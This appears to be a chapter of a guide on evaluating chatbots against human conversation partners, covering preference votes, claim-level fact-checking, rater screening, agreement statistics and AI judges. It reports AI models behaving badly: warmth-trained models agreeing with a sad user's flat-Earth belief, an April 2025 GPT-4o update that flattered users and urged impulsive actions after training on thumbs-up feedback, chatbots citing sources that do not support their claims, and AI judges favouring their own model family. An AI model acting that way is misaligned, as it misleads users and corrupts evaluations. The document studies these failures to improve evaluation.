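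In the published version, warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user sounded sad. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. This is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. (The abstract speaks of increases of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average and presumably describes the harder conditions.)

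Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from human writers to avoid contradicting people when trying to be kind, as humans often do. To check whether the training itself was to blame, they trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower.

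Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, once with the replies in their original tone and once with warm rewrites. Training on the original replies hurt the models' performance at least as much as training on the warm ones. On a test of common misconceptions, for example, a small Llama model fell from 74% to 65% with either version. They attribute the declines to the mismatch between long chat conversations and the short factual questions in the tests.

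The two studies are hard to reconcile. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and mostly different models. They also compared warm rewrites with untouched replies, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared them with cold rewrites. If rewriting improved some of the old ChatGPT replies, that could have hidden harm from the warm tone. Shi and colleagues say tone still mattered on some tasks.

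In experiments that used instructions without any training, telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply lowered its score on general knowledge questions from 73% to 62%. The test looked for an exact match with the right answer, so a chatty reply may have lost some points for its wording. The model got its best score on those questions when told to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. The effect also varied with the model and the task. Telling a Llama model to be warm in every reply raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65% but halved its score in medical reasoning.

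A warm chatbot therefore isn't necessarily less accurate, but an evaluator can't assume that changing its tone hasn't affected its accuracy. A preference test would be a poor way to detect any added errors, because the same change also makes the chatbot more likeable.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

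A change to the training was probably part of the cause. Developers improve a model by rewarding replies that score well on several measures, and OpenAI had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early view was that this and other changes had together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy. It acknowledges that this kind of feedback from users can favour agreeable replies.

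Before releasing the update, OpenAI had a small number of users try the new model and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. These results looked good, and so did most of the automatic tests, though none of those tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

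The users' approval was weak evidence because OpenAI had used the same kind of approval to train the model. A model that learns to get a thumbs-up by agreeing with people will also do well when people choose the reply they like. The test needed to measure something that the training hadn't rewarded, such as how the model replies when the user is wrong. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and hold back a release over problems like this, even if user tests look good.

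The case is limited as evidence about accuracy because OpenAI didn't publish the vote counts or say how many of the flattering replies were false, and encouraging an impulsive decision isn't the same as getting a fact wrong. The time scale also mattered. In an earlier statement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user may enjoy the first compliment and vote for it, then be tired of compliments by the end of the week.

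Interactive tests may reward flattery more than static tests do, because the person who votes is also the person being flattered. When Chatbot 1 tells Ana that she did everything right, a rater in a static test is only reading the compliment and doesn't share any guilt she feels about her dead basil. Interactive tests are still better at exposing repetition and nonsense.

### When the friendlier reply deserves to win

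People who rely on preference votes can argue that raters who choose a friendly but wrong reply aren't making a mistake, because friendliness is part of what makes a reply good in small talk. If Ana says that her basil must have hated her and Ben replies that basil hates everyone, marking him down for inaccuracy would be silly. Even a real error may matter less than kindness when the error has no consequences.

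This is a fair point, so a vote for Chatbot 1 isn't wrong in itself. But the evaluator would be mistaken to report the win as evidence that the chatbot is more accurate or gives better advice.

But the argument applies only to raters who knew about the error. A rater who knows that basil lives for months and still prefers Chatbot 1 has decided that comfort matters more than the fact. The win rate counts that vote the same as one from a rater who believed the claim about two weeks and made no such decision. An evaluator could separate them by pointing out the error after the vote and letting raters vote again. If few change their votes, the chatbot won because people valued its warmth, but if many do, its lead depended on raters not knowing about the error.

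Saphra and colleagues recommend evaluating advice by measuring what the text enables people to do. Translation researchers, for instance, have tested whether readers could answer questions about a document after reading only its translation. For the basil item, an evaluator could show each reply to a different group and ask what they would do with the next plant.

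## Checking facts separately from preference

An evaluator can catch errors that raters miss by asking a separate group to check whether each reply is true. The raters still vote on preference, so each reply has two results, its votes and its errors.

### From a reply to a verdict on each claim

One reply can contain a true statement, a false one and some small talk, so checkers usually judge single claims instead of whole replies.

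1. **Split the reply into claims that make sense alone.** Conversation makes this harder. In one collection of dialogues for fact-checking research, 42.1% of the claims contain a pronoun, according to *BiCon-Gate* (2026). Nobody can look up "it only lives for two weeks" without knowing what "it" is. Claims can also be implied. The method of Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, finds two claims in "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique", one about embroidery and one about the speaker.
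2. **Set aside what nobody can check.** *TRILOGUE* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark of spoken dialogues, excludes opinions, greetings, expressions of emotion, filler and questions that assert nothing.
3. **Compare each remaining claim with evidence** and mark it true, false or undecided.
4. **Report the errors beside the vote.**

The table applies the first three steps to the basil replies.

| Words in the reply | Claim to check | Verdict |
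|---|---|---|
| Ben: "same here lol" | None (small talk) | Set aside |
| Ben: "they cram like 20 plants into one pot" | Supermarket basil pots hold about 20 plants | True |
| Ben: "try splitting it up" | Dividing the plants helps them survive | True |
| Chatbot 1: "Basil only lives for about two weeks" | The same | False |
| Chatbot 1: "you did everything right" | Ana cared for the plant correctly | Undecided |
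| Chatbot 1: "Your kitchen must smell wonderful!" | None (small talk) | Set aside |
| Chatbot 2: "Maybe it needs more light" | Too little light can kill basil | True |

Advice such as "Try splitting it up" isn't a statement, but leaving it out would let a chatbot give harmful advice without it counting as an error. The table therefore lists the claim that the advice relies on.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, describe a thorough version of this procedure. They collected two chatbot answers to each of 85 questions based on misleading information from Japanese social media, and had a language model split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators judged whether every claim was true on a stated date, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. The annotators used only web pages from approved domains,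 such as government, university and newspaper sites. They also marked whether each claim answered the question directly or was an aside.

The evidence supported 48.6% of the claims, contradicted 13.1% and left 29.2% undecided. The other 9.1% were opinions or other statements that can't be true or false. Among the rest, the error rate is 21% if undecided claims are left out and 14% if they are included, so readers need to know how undecided claims were counted, as they do with ties. Neither figure describes today's chatbots, because the questions were about misinformation and the answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

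Checking each claim cost about $7.50, more than all 600 votes in the ChatEval example ($7.20). At 11 claims per answer, that comes to about $85. Chat replies are often much shorter. An evaluator who can't afford to check them all can check a random sample.

### Factual errors and unfaithful replies

A factual error is a false claim about the world, such as Chatbot 1's claim that basil lives for two weeks. An unfaithful reply adds to or contradicts the source text it was meant to draw on. Suppose Ana pastes in a care leaflet that covers only watering and asks what it recommends. A chatbot that answers "a sunny windowsill" is unfaithful to the leaflet, although basil does grow well in sun. If the leaflet included the claim that basil lives for two weeks, a chatbot could repeat it faithfully and still be wrong.

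A chatbot can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models to cite a source for each factual claim, then checked whether the source existed and whether it supported the claim. One reply cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, as evidence that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper says the answers should not change over time. On research questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search got the source wrong for 6.4% of claims, but 51.6% of its claims lacked support in the source. A reader who only checks that the cited paper exists would miss most of these failures.

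An unsupported claim may still be true, and unsupported claims can far outnumber contradicted ones. Lewis and colleagues had three linguistics students compare 888 claims from conversations with the documents behind them. The documents supported 418 claims, lacked evidence for 213 and contradicted only 8, although the researchers had deliberately included conversations that seemed to contain contradictions. The remaining claims were mostly opinions and personal remarks.

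Checkers can leave fewer claims marked unsupported by searching more sources. The automatic method in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compares each claim with Wikipedia, then searches the web for support if Wikipedia doesn't provide it. If it still finds no support, it labels the claim unsupported, which is more accurate than calling it false.

### The human reply needs the same check

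People who are shown the facts don't necessarily stick to them when they reply. Li and colleagues took conversations for ACUTE-EVAL from Wizard of Wikipedia, in which the informed speaker sees a short passage on the topic before replying. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) audited the human replies in this dataset and two similar ones. Two linguists read 200 replies from each dataset and judged whether the passage alone supported each reply.

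| Dataset | Wholly unsupported | Partly unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% |
| CMU-DoG (films) | 61.4% | 5.1% | 66.5% |
| TopicalChat | 46.8% | 17.1% | 63.9% |

The linguists' agreement, corrected for chance, was high (0.83 to 0.89). When four trained crowd workers judged 4,000 Wizard of Wikipedia replies, the total rose to 74.4%.

Dziri and colleagues count a reply as a hallucination if the passage doesn't support it, "even if it is true in the real world", so these figures don't mean that most of people's replies were false. In all three datasets, more than half of the hallucinations were opinions, feelings or personal experiences. For example, one speaker, given a passage about time-travel stories, replied that their favourite version was in a Harry Potter story. The Wizard of Wikipedia passages are also only about 27 words long, so almost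 anyone with something to add will go beyond them. Some of the added facts may well have been false, but nobody checked them against other sources.

Being faithful doesn't make a reply good either. Dziri and colleagues also tested CTRL, a model whose training rewarded staying close to the passage. Only 36.0% of its Wizard of Wikipedia replies were unsupported, a far smaller share than among the human replies, so a test that counted only unsupported replies would have ranked CTRL above the people. But another 42.0% of its replies were supported but uncooperative, mostly because CTRL copied large parts of the passage without fitting them to the conversation.

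An evaluator should have the same checkers compare the human and chatbot replies against real-world facts, without telling them who wrote each reply. Comparing a chatbot's factual error rate with Dziri's 62% would make people look far less accurate than they are.

Personal remarks remain a problem even then. "Same here" is harmless small talk when Ben says it, but it is false from a chatbot, which has never owned a plant. Checkers who don't know who wrote it will set it aside in both cases. *FaithDial* (2022), a follow-up dataset, has the informed speaker take the role of a bot, which leaves less room for invented personal histories. In an ordinary test, the evaluator can mark such remarks separately after the blind checks.

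### Marking behaviours turn by turn

A cheaper approach is to mark whole replies for specific faults. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) introduced ABC-Eval, in which annotators read a conversation and answer yes-or-no questions about each chatbot turn. The method splits its 16 labels into eight tasks so that annotators don't have to remember them all at once.

| Task | Labels |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Uninterpretable |
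| Manners | Antisocial |
| Personal information | States a preference; describes its own life |
| Emotion | Empathetic; lacks empathy |
| Common sense | Contradicts common knowledge |
| Facts | Uses a fact accurately; invents or misstates a fact |
| Consistency | Contradicts itself; contradicts its partner; repeats itself |
| Relevance | Ignores the partner; irrelevant; follows up; switches topic |

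The researchers tried ABC-Eval on 400 conversations between students and four chatbots: Blender2, Blender-Decode, BART-FiD-RAG and Emora. Annotators first trained on three specially written conversations, and those who still made too many mistakes on the last one couldn't continue. Other annotators rated each turn, rated whole conversations, or compared two side by side. On 100 conversations that two people annotated, agreement was higher for most ABC-Eval labels than for most ratings or side-by-side choices.

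The next table shows how many of the six pairs of chatbots differed significantly (at the 5% level) under each method. ABC-Eval has no question about informativeness, so the table uses its label for false facts as the nearest equivalent.

| Method | Question | Pairs told apart | Median time per conversation, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Eval | Does this turn invent or misstate a fact? | 6 | 25.6 minutes |
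| Turn ratings | How informative is this turn? | 4 | 19.9 minutes |
| Conversation ratings | How informative is the chatbot? | 2 | 2.8 minutes |
| Side-by-side choice | Which chatbot is more informative? | 1 | 4.4 minutes |

The advantage of ABC-Eval is probably smaller than six to one. A chatbot can be informative and wrong, so the questions measure different things. The comparison also used 32 conversations per chatbot. Side-by-side choice produced 32 votes per pair, while ABC-Eval had about 15 chatbot turns to mark in each conversation. If the statistical test treated those turns as independent, it would have reported significant differences too often.

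Still, the fact labels recorded errors that the students' own ratings largely missed. According to *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, labels for factual knowledge poorly predicted how good the students thought a conversation was, while violations of common sense were among the best predictors. One reason may be that false facts were rarer. Blender2 misstated a fact in fewer than 1% of its turns, whereas the chatbots violated common sense in about 15–20% of theirs. Students may also have been less likely to notice false facts than absurd remarks.

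Blender2's 1% error rate is a share of all its turns, including those that stated no facts. Only about 20% of its turns used a fact accurately, so nearly 5% of the turns that stated facts could have been wrong.

### How often checkers are wrong

Fact checkers make mistakes too. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online raters and an AI checker with web search to judge 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies, then compared the verdicts with labels from more careful human raters.

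| Checker | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| One person | 24.9% |
| Majority of several people | 19.4% |
| AI checker | 12.3% |
| AI checker, with people deciding the 280 sentences it was least sure of | 10.7% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 8.7% |

The last two figures may slightly overstate performance, because the researchers used the same sentences to choose when the AI should hand over to people.

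On the 280 difficult sentences, the AI's search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. When raters also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they tended to accept its mistakes. With practice, individual raters working alone were wrong only 17.3% of the time in a later round, and the quotations no longer helped them.

Language models can check claims on their own, but they are less accurate on the claims that matter most. Niwa and colleagues gave six models a claim and the relevant part of the web page behind the human verdict. The models chose the right verdict 65% to 75% of the time, and all six did worse on claims that directly answered the question than on asides. Models can also be more likely to accept a claim when it appears in a fluent answer. One small open model labelled 54% of claims as supported when given each claim with its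 evidence, and 93% when also given the question and the full answer. The extra context had much less effect on the two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5.

Other automatic checkers have come closer to human judgment. Fan and colleagues' checker agreed with two postgraduates on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5%. The postgraduates needed around ten hours to check about 120 claims in ten replies. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that AI judges with a fact-checking tool picked the more accurate of two long factual answers more often than human annotators did.

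Even a good checker can distort an error rate. If 10 of a chatbot's 100 claims are false, and a checker is right about 90% of the time on both true and false claims, it will flag 9 of the false claims and 9 of the 90 true ones. It will therefore report an error rate of 18%, and half of its flags will be wrong. If 20 claims were false, it would report 26%, so doubling the true rate would raise the reported rate by less than half.

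A second person should confirm each flagged claim before it counts against a reply. This removes false alarms but doesn't find missed errors, so they should also recheck a sample of the claims that passed.

### Three ways to combine truth with the vote

Suppose raters compare a model's replies with human ones in 100 contexts and can't declare ties. The model wins 60 comparisons, but checkers find factual errors in 18 of those winning replies. The human replies win the other 40, and checkers find errors in 4 of those.

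If a win counts only when the preferred reply is accurate, the model's 60–40 lead becomes 42–36, and the other 22 comparisons have no winner. With those 22 excluded, the model's win rate is 54% instead of 60%.

**A veto on false replies** means that a true reply beats a false one, whatever the vote. The evaluator therefore has to check the losing replies as well as the winning ones. Suppose the human reply was true in 15 of the 18 comparisons the model won with a false reply, and the model's reply was true in 3 of the 4 comparisons the human won with a false reply. Adding these to the wins with true replies gives the model 42 + 3 = 45 wins and the humans 36 + 15 = 51. In the other 4 comparisons, both replies are false and neither wins.

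Scoring preference and accuracy separately leaves the vote at 60–40 and counts errors in all the replies, including those that lost. For example, 28 of the model's 100 replies might contain an error, compared with 12 of the human replies.

| Rule | Model | Human | No winner | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote alone | 60 | 40 | 0 | How many wins went to false replies |
| Accurate winners only | 42 | 36 | 22 | Whether the reply that lost to a false one was true |
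| Veto on false replies | 45 | 51 | 4 | What raters preferred, and how serious the errors were |
| Two scores | 60 (28 with errors) | 40 (12 with errors) | 0 | Whether the false replies were the ones that won |

Counting only accurate winners is simple, but it gives Ben no credit for being right when Chatbot 1 beats him with a falsehood. The veto gives him the win. The veto suits questions about medicine doses, where an appealing but false answer can do harm, but it is too harsh for small talk because it penalizes getting the year of a film wrong as heavily as recommending a poison.

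The veto also favours replies that make few claims, so a chatbot could avoid vetoes by answering every question with another question. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, a reply with one claim has a 5% chance of a veto and a reply with ten has a 40% chance.

Separate scores avoid these problems but leave the reader to decide how much weight to give accuracy. The evaluator should also publish how the errors and votes overlap. In this example, 18 of the model's 60 winning replies and 10 of its 40 losing replies contained errors. Accuracy may also need more than one score. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) had journalists judge more than 3,000 AI replies about the news separately on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context.

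An error rate also depends on whether it counts claims or replies. In OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT traffic with web browsing, 12.7% of claims by its o3 model were wrong, while 22.0% of o3's replies had at least one major wrong claim. At nearly nine claims per reply, about 70% of replies would contain an error if errors were spread at random. Most of the errors must therefore have been minor or concentrated in a few replies, and neither percentage alone shows which.

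A fact check should count replies that decline to answer separately from right and wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA. The first answered 22% of the questions correctly, got 26% wrong and declined to answer 52%. The second answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and almost never declined. A score that counted only right answers would put the second model slightly ahead.

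No rule fully separates accuracy from preference, because some raters will have noticed errors and voted against them. Taking wins away from inaccurate replies afterwards therefore partly counts those errors twice. Since the model wins under one rule here and loses under another, the evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the votes.

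## Who judges and how raters are screened

Chatbot 1 loses votes for its false claim about basil only among raters who notice the error. The evaluator's choice of raters therefore determines which faults can lose votes and whose preferences the win rate measures.

| Rater | Is well placed to notice | May well miss | Whose preference the vote represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | Rudeness, repetition, replies that ignore the context | Errors that take knowledge or time to find, and in-jokes | Paid strangers who won't use the advice |
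| Volunteer on a public site | Whether a reply helps with her own question | Anything she would have to look up | People who like trying out chatbots |
| Domain expert | Wrong or risky advice | How the advice sounds to a beginner | Members of a profession |
| Person in the conversation | Whether the reply answers what she meant | Errors on the very subject she asked about | The person the reply was for |

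### Experts and general readers

Some of the clearest evidence on rater expertise comes from fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and people with a master's degree in creative writing imitate well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Then 28 readers with the same degree and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

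When the models had only instructions and examples to work from, the winner depended on who was judging. The experts chose the AI excerpt as better written about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57% of the time. The published odds ratios, 0.13 and 1.82, look more extreme because they divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the odds.

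When the researchers trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works, which removed many of its clichés, experts chose the AI excerpt 58% of the time and general readers 70%, so the experts weren't simply favoring human writers. But the experts had also written the human excerpts. None judged their own, but they may have shared the other writers' idea of good writing.

Experts don't always favour human replies when they judge advice. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians rated replies to a newspaper advice column without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI replies higher for two kinds of empathy. The AI replies also scored slightly higher for scientific quality, but that difference could have been due to chance. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, young people found ChatGPT's answers more relevant and useful than those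 of health professionals, while professionals saw no significant difference. The young people's ratings are better evidence of what users would welcome, though professionals can probably judge better what would help them.

Answers judged by experts still need a separate fact check. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared how a hospital's drug information centre and ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 model, answered 70 real questions. Three doctors, with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience, all preferred the centre's answers. They agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (0.94, corrected for chance) but poorly on whether an answer contained a factual error (0.49). All three doctors also co-wrote the paper.

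### Guessing which text a machine wrote

Untrained raters struggled to recognise machine-written text even before ChatGPT. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowd workers whether people or machines had written stories, news articles and recipes. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9%, no better than chance, when it was GPT-3. In a sample of their reasons, 47% of the points were about form, such as spelling and style, and 25% were about content. Some workers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human and others as a sign of a machine.

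Three practice texts with answers and explanations raised accuracy to only 55%, but the share of raters' points that were about content doubled. Such training may be more useful for getting raters to read closely than for helping them spot machine-written text.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that these frequent users detect AI-generated text accurately. A test that asks which reply seems more human may therefore give different results with heavy chatbot users than with others, so evaluators should record how often raters use chatbots.

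Raters can also lean towards one answer when neither is right. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 251 judges which of two opinion pieces a human had written. Both writers had used the same chatbot, and most of the submitted text matched its replies almost word for word, so the votes measured only how human each piece seemed. The judges still favoured writers who had been warned about AI detection, by 54% to 46%. With only 21 writers, a few convincing pieces could have produced this gap.

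### Removing careless raters

Evaluators screen raters because random clicks pull every result towards 50-50. Suppose 70 of 100 raters read the replies and choose the chatbot 60% of the time, while the other 30 click at random. The chatbot then wins 57% of the votes. A check with one obvious right answer removes about half of the random clickers and raises the result to 58.2%. Three such checks raise it to 59.5%. Both figures assume that every attentive rater passes.

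Researchers can also screen raters by their work record and the reasons they write for their ratings. Clark and colleagues admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95% on at least 1,000 earlier tasks. They still rejected 445 people (18.6%) across their experiments for faults such as copying text from the task into their explanations or giving a reason that didn't match their rating.

Screening can make crowd workers more expensive than local students. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, researchers discarded the work of 23 of 41 crowd workers but still had to pay them. This raised the cost per 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33, compared with $68.75 for local students.

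### How a check can build in the result

In ACUTE-EVAL, Li and colleagues removed any rater who preferred a weak chatbot to a person. This check is circular if the test is meant to find out whether people prefer human conversation, because raters have to show that preference before their votes count.

Suppose 100 raters all read carefully. Sixty like casual replies and choose the human reply 60% of the time in the main test. The other 40 like polished replies and choose the human reply 30% of the time. Without screening, the human replies get 48% of the votes.

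| Chatbot in the check | Casual-reply fans who pass | Polished-reply fans who pass | Human win rate in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | – | 48% |
| Incoherent | 98% | 95% | 48% |
| Polished but dull | 90% | 50% | 52% |

The polished but dull chatbot turns a human loss into a win, although the check removes no careless raters at all.

ACUTE-EVAL's screening can be defended on the grounds that its control chatbot was very weak. Choosing a chatbot that keeps repeating itself mostly shows inattention rather than taste. The published results support this defence, because some chatbots came close to people or narrowly beat them even after the screening.

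A control pair is a less reliable way to screen raters when attentive people disagree about it. When Li and colleagues tested question wordings on similar pairs, between one rater in eight and nearly one in four went against the majority, even on the PersonaChat questions they later used. Some were probably careless, but others may have had a reason. The human conversation might be dull or full of jokes the rater doesn't know, and a rater asked which speaker is friendlier may reasonably choose a repetitive chatbot. The check also becomes riskier if an evaluator replaces the old chatbot with a newer one whose faults are harder to see.

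The examples used to screen judges can also bias them. In the DialoGPT study, Zhang and colleagues took clear-cut examples from human replies and from PersonalityChat, an older Microsoft chatbot, and used them to catch careless judges and train the others. They suspected that this pushed the results towards the extremes. PersonalityChat was also in the main test, where judges preferred DialoGPT on relevance by 72% to 19%. Judges who had practised on clear-cut examples of PersonalityChat's replies may have learned to mark it down. The effect on the comparison between DialoGPT and people is less clear, but if the examples led judges to favour human replies, the re-ranked version of DialoGPT won despite that bias.

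An evaluator can avoid the circularity by using control items that contain no human reply. She could pair a chatbot's reply to Ana with the same chatbot's reply to a question about car insurance, and ask raters which one fits the conversation. The deliberately bad chatbot used by Ji and colleagues works on a similar principle. If her control items do include human replies, those replies should be obviously right for the context in half the items and obviously wrong in the other half. She should also publish the win rate with and without the raters she removed.

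### Agreement beyond chance

Raters can agree often without being reliable, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. In the table, two raters judge 100 pairs from a close contest and 100 from a one-sided one. When they disagree, each rater picks the chatbot half the time, so both choose it equally often overall.

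| | Close contest | One-sided contest |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the chatbot | 40 | 82 |
| Both choose the human | 40 | 2 |
| They disagree | 20 | 16 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 84% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.11 |

If two raters each choose the chatbot 90% of the time and vote independently, they will both choose the chatbot in 81% of pairs and both choose the human in 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. Actual agreement of 84% is barely higher, which makes kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, low. The raters may still have read every reply carefully, but with so few human wins they had little opportunity to show that they can recognise one. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw counts with kappa. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, is interpreted in much the same way but can handle more than two raters and missing votes.

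Frequent ties also make raters agree by chance. In the PRIMEAPE dataset of Mikhailov and colleagues, annotators called 94.6% of safety comparisons ties. Two annotators who chose ties at random at that rate would agree on about 90% of items.

### When disagreement is a matter of taste

Suppose half the raters always choose the warmer reply, half always choose the shorter one, and the warmer reply is never the shorter one. Every rater is perfectly consistent, yet two raters picked at random agree only half the time and kappa is about zero. The average vote is 50-50 even though the two groups have firm and opposite preferences.

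Differences in taste may partly explain the low agreement among general readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. On writing quality, kappa was 0.41 among expert readers and 0.08 among general readers, whose tastes the researchers had expected to vary more. Carelessness can't fully explain the general readers' choices, because their preference for AI text was much too large to be chance. Agreement was also close to zero in the study by Clark and colleagues, but the question there had a right answer, so differences in taste are a poor explanation.

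Raters can also disagree because a text is ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 crowd workers label texts that other people had already labelled. Two workers were 10 percentage points more likely to disagree on a text if the earlier labellers had split on it than if they had been unanimous. Random clicking alone would not produce this difference. However, the workers agreed with the earlier labellers less than AI models did, so ambiguity was probably not the only cause of disagreement.

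An evaluator can distinguish unusual taste from carelessness by showing raters a few of the same pairs again later. A rater who makes the same unusual choice both times probably means it. Removing everyone who disagrees with the majority would raise agreement, but only by excluding the minority's preferences from the result.

### Crowd workers who use AI

Some votes from crowd workers may now come from a chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers that appeared to come from AI. The paper cites estimates that 30–40% of crowd workers use AI to produce text. (Nine of the researchers admitted using AI to fill in the survey itself.)

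These figures are about writing, so they can't be applied directly to votes. A worker who only has to click saves less effort by asking a chatbot. But chatbot use is harder to detect in votes, because researchers mostly look for unusually fast work and an AI-like writing style, and a vote includes no writing to check.

If crowd workers write the human replies with a chatbot's help, the test compares AI with AI, even though one side is labeled human. If they use a chatbot to vote, its biases carry over into the result. Suppose people would split 50-50, but 30% of the votes come from a model that picks the tested chatbot's reply 70% of the time. The tested chatbot then gets 56% of the votes.

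Attention checks offer little protection against AI votes. Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that AI answers can pass standard quality checks, and a chatbot could probably tell a human conversation from a repetitive one easily. Screening could even raise the share of AI votes, because it may remove tired people but let the AI votes through. Disabling copy and paste makes AI less convenient to use, but a worker can still photograph the screen. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) looks for ways to assess crowd data, including preference votes, when some of it comes from AI and nobody knows the right answers.

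### When an AI model replaces the rater

An AI judge doesn't get tired and can do well when the question is explicit. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how experts, crowd workers and AI models marked features of 200 supportive conversations. Median agreement (kappa) was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between experts and an AI model, and 0.33 between experts and the crowd. The wording of the question mattered for experts too. Their kappa was 0.76 on whether a reply tried to explore the other person's feelings, but 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of them.

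Choosing the better of two replies is a less clearly defined task, and the order of the replies affects many AI judges. Mikhailov and colleagues showed pairs of replies to 12 models in both orders. The models chose whichever reply came first both times in 15.0% of cases, and whichever came second in 4.2%. On average, they kept their verdict in 64.8% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its verdict in 86.8% of cases and showed almost no preference for either position, so the problem depends heavily on the model.

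In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in four families of older open models, where swapping the order of the replies reversed 55.4% of verdicts. Choosing at random would reverse about half, so indecision alone can't explain this. Counterbalancing cancels the bias toward one position by turning each reversed verdict into a tie, but it also discards any real preference the judge had on that pair.

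AI judges also tend to favour text from related models. To avoid mistaking good replies for favouritism, Awuni and colleagues compared the support that a model family's replies received from a judge in the same family with the support they received from judges in other families. Support from the same-family judge was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher. Mikhailov and colleagues found favouritism of 5.2 to 11.0 points in nine of the 12 pairings of judge and related model they tested.

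AI judges may favour text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. In Awuni's study, text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, word piece by word piece, as text from other families. Allowing for predictability reduced the measured favouritism by 61%, though this doesn't prove that predictability caused it. Neither study included human replies, but if AI judges favour predictable text, Ben's "cram like 20 plants into one pot" could be at a disadvantage against any chatbot's reply, even one from outside the judge's family.

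AI judges may have learned some of their biases from people, because developers train models on human ratings. People also favour familiar text and longer replies, though their preference for length is weaker than that of AI judges. AI judges' tendency to trust a confident tone may also come from people. Their strong position effects are harder to explain this way, because people show much weaker ones.

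Repeating the question or adding more judges helps only with some of these problems. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to compare the same closely matched answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its own most common one, and taking the majority of 11 votes usually recovered that verdict. But repetition can't remove a bias that is present every time. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE agreed with each other (0.46) more than with people (0.28), and their majority vote did no better than the best single judge. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator gave a different one, most often a tie where the judges had picked a winner.

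An evaluator who uses an AI judge should therefore choose one unrelated to any chatbot in the test, show it each pair of replies in both orders, and compare a sample of its verdicts with votes from the people the claim is about. If the claim is that people like Ana prefer the chatbot, the AI verdicts are only a prediction of how those people would vote.

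## From votes to a verdict

In the DialoGPT study by Zhang and colleagues, the re-ranked version of the chatbot got 2,871 votes for relevance, the human comments got 2,607, and 522 votes were neutral. The chatbot is ahead, but a different sample of 2,000 Reddit messages might have put it behind. Before claiming that the chatbot's replies are more relevant, an evaluator has to work out how large a lead could arise by chance alone.

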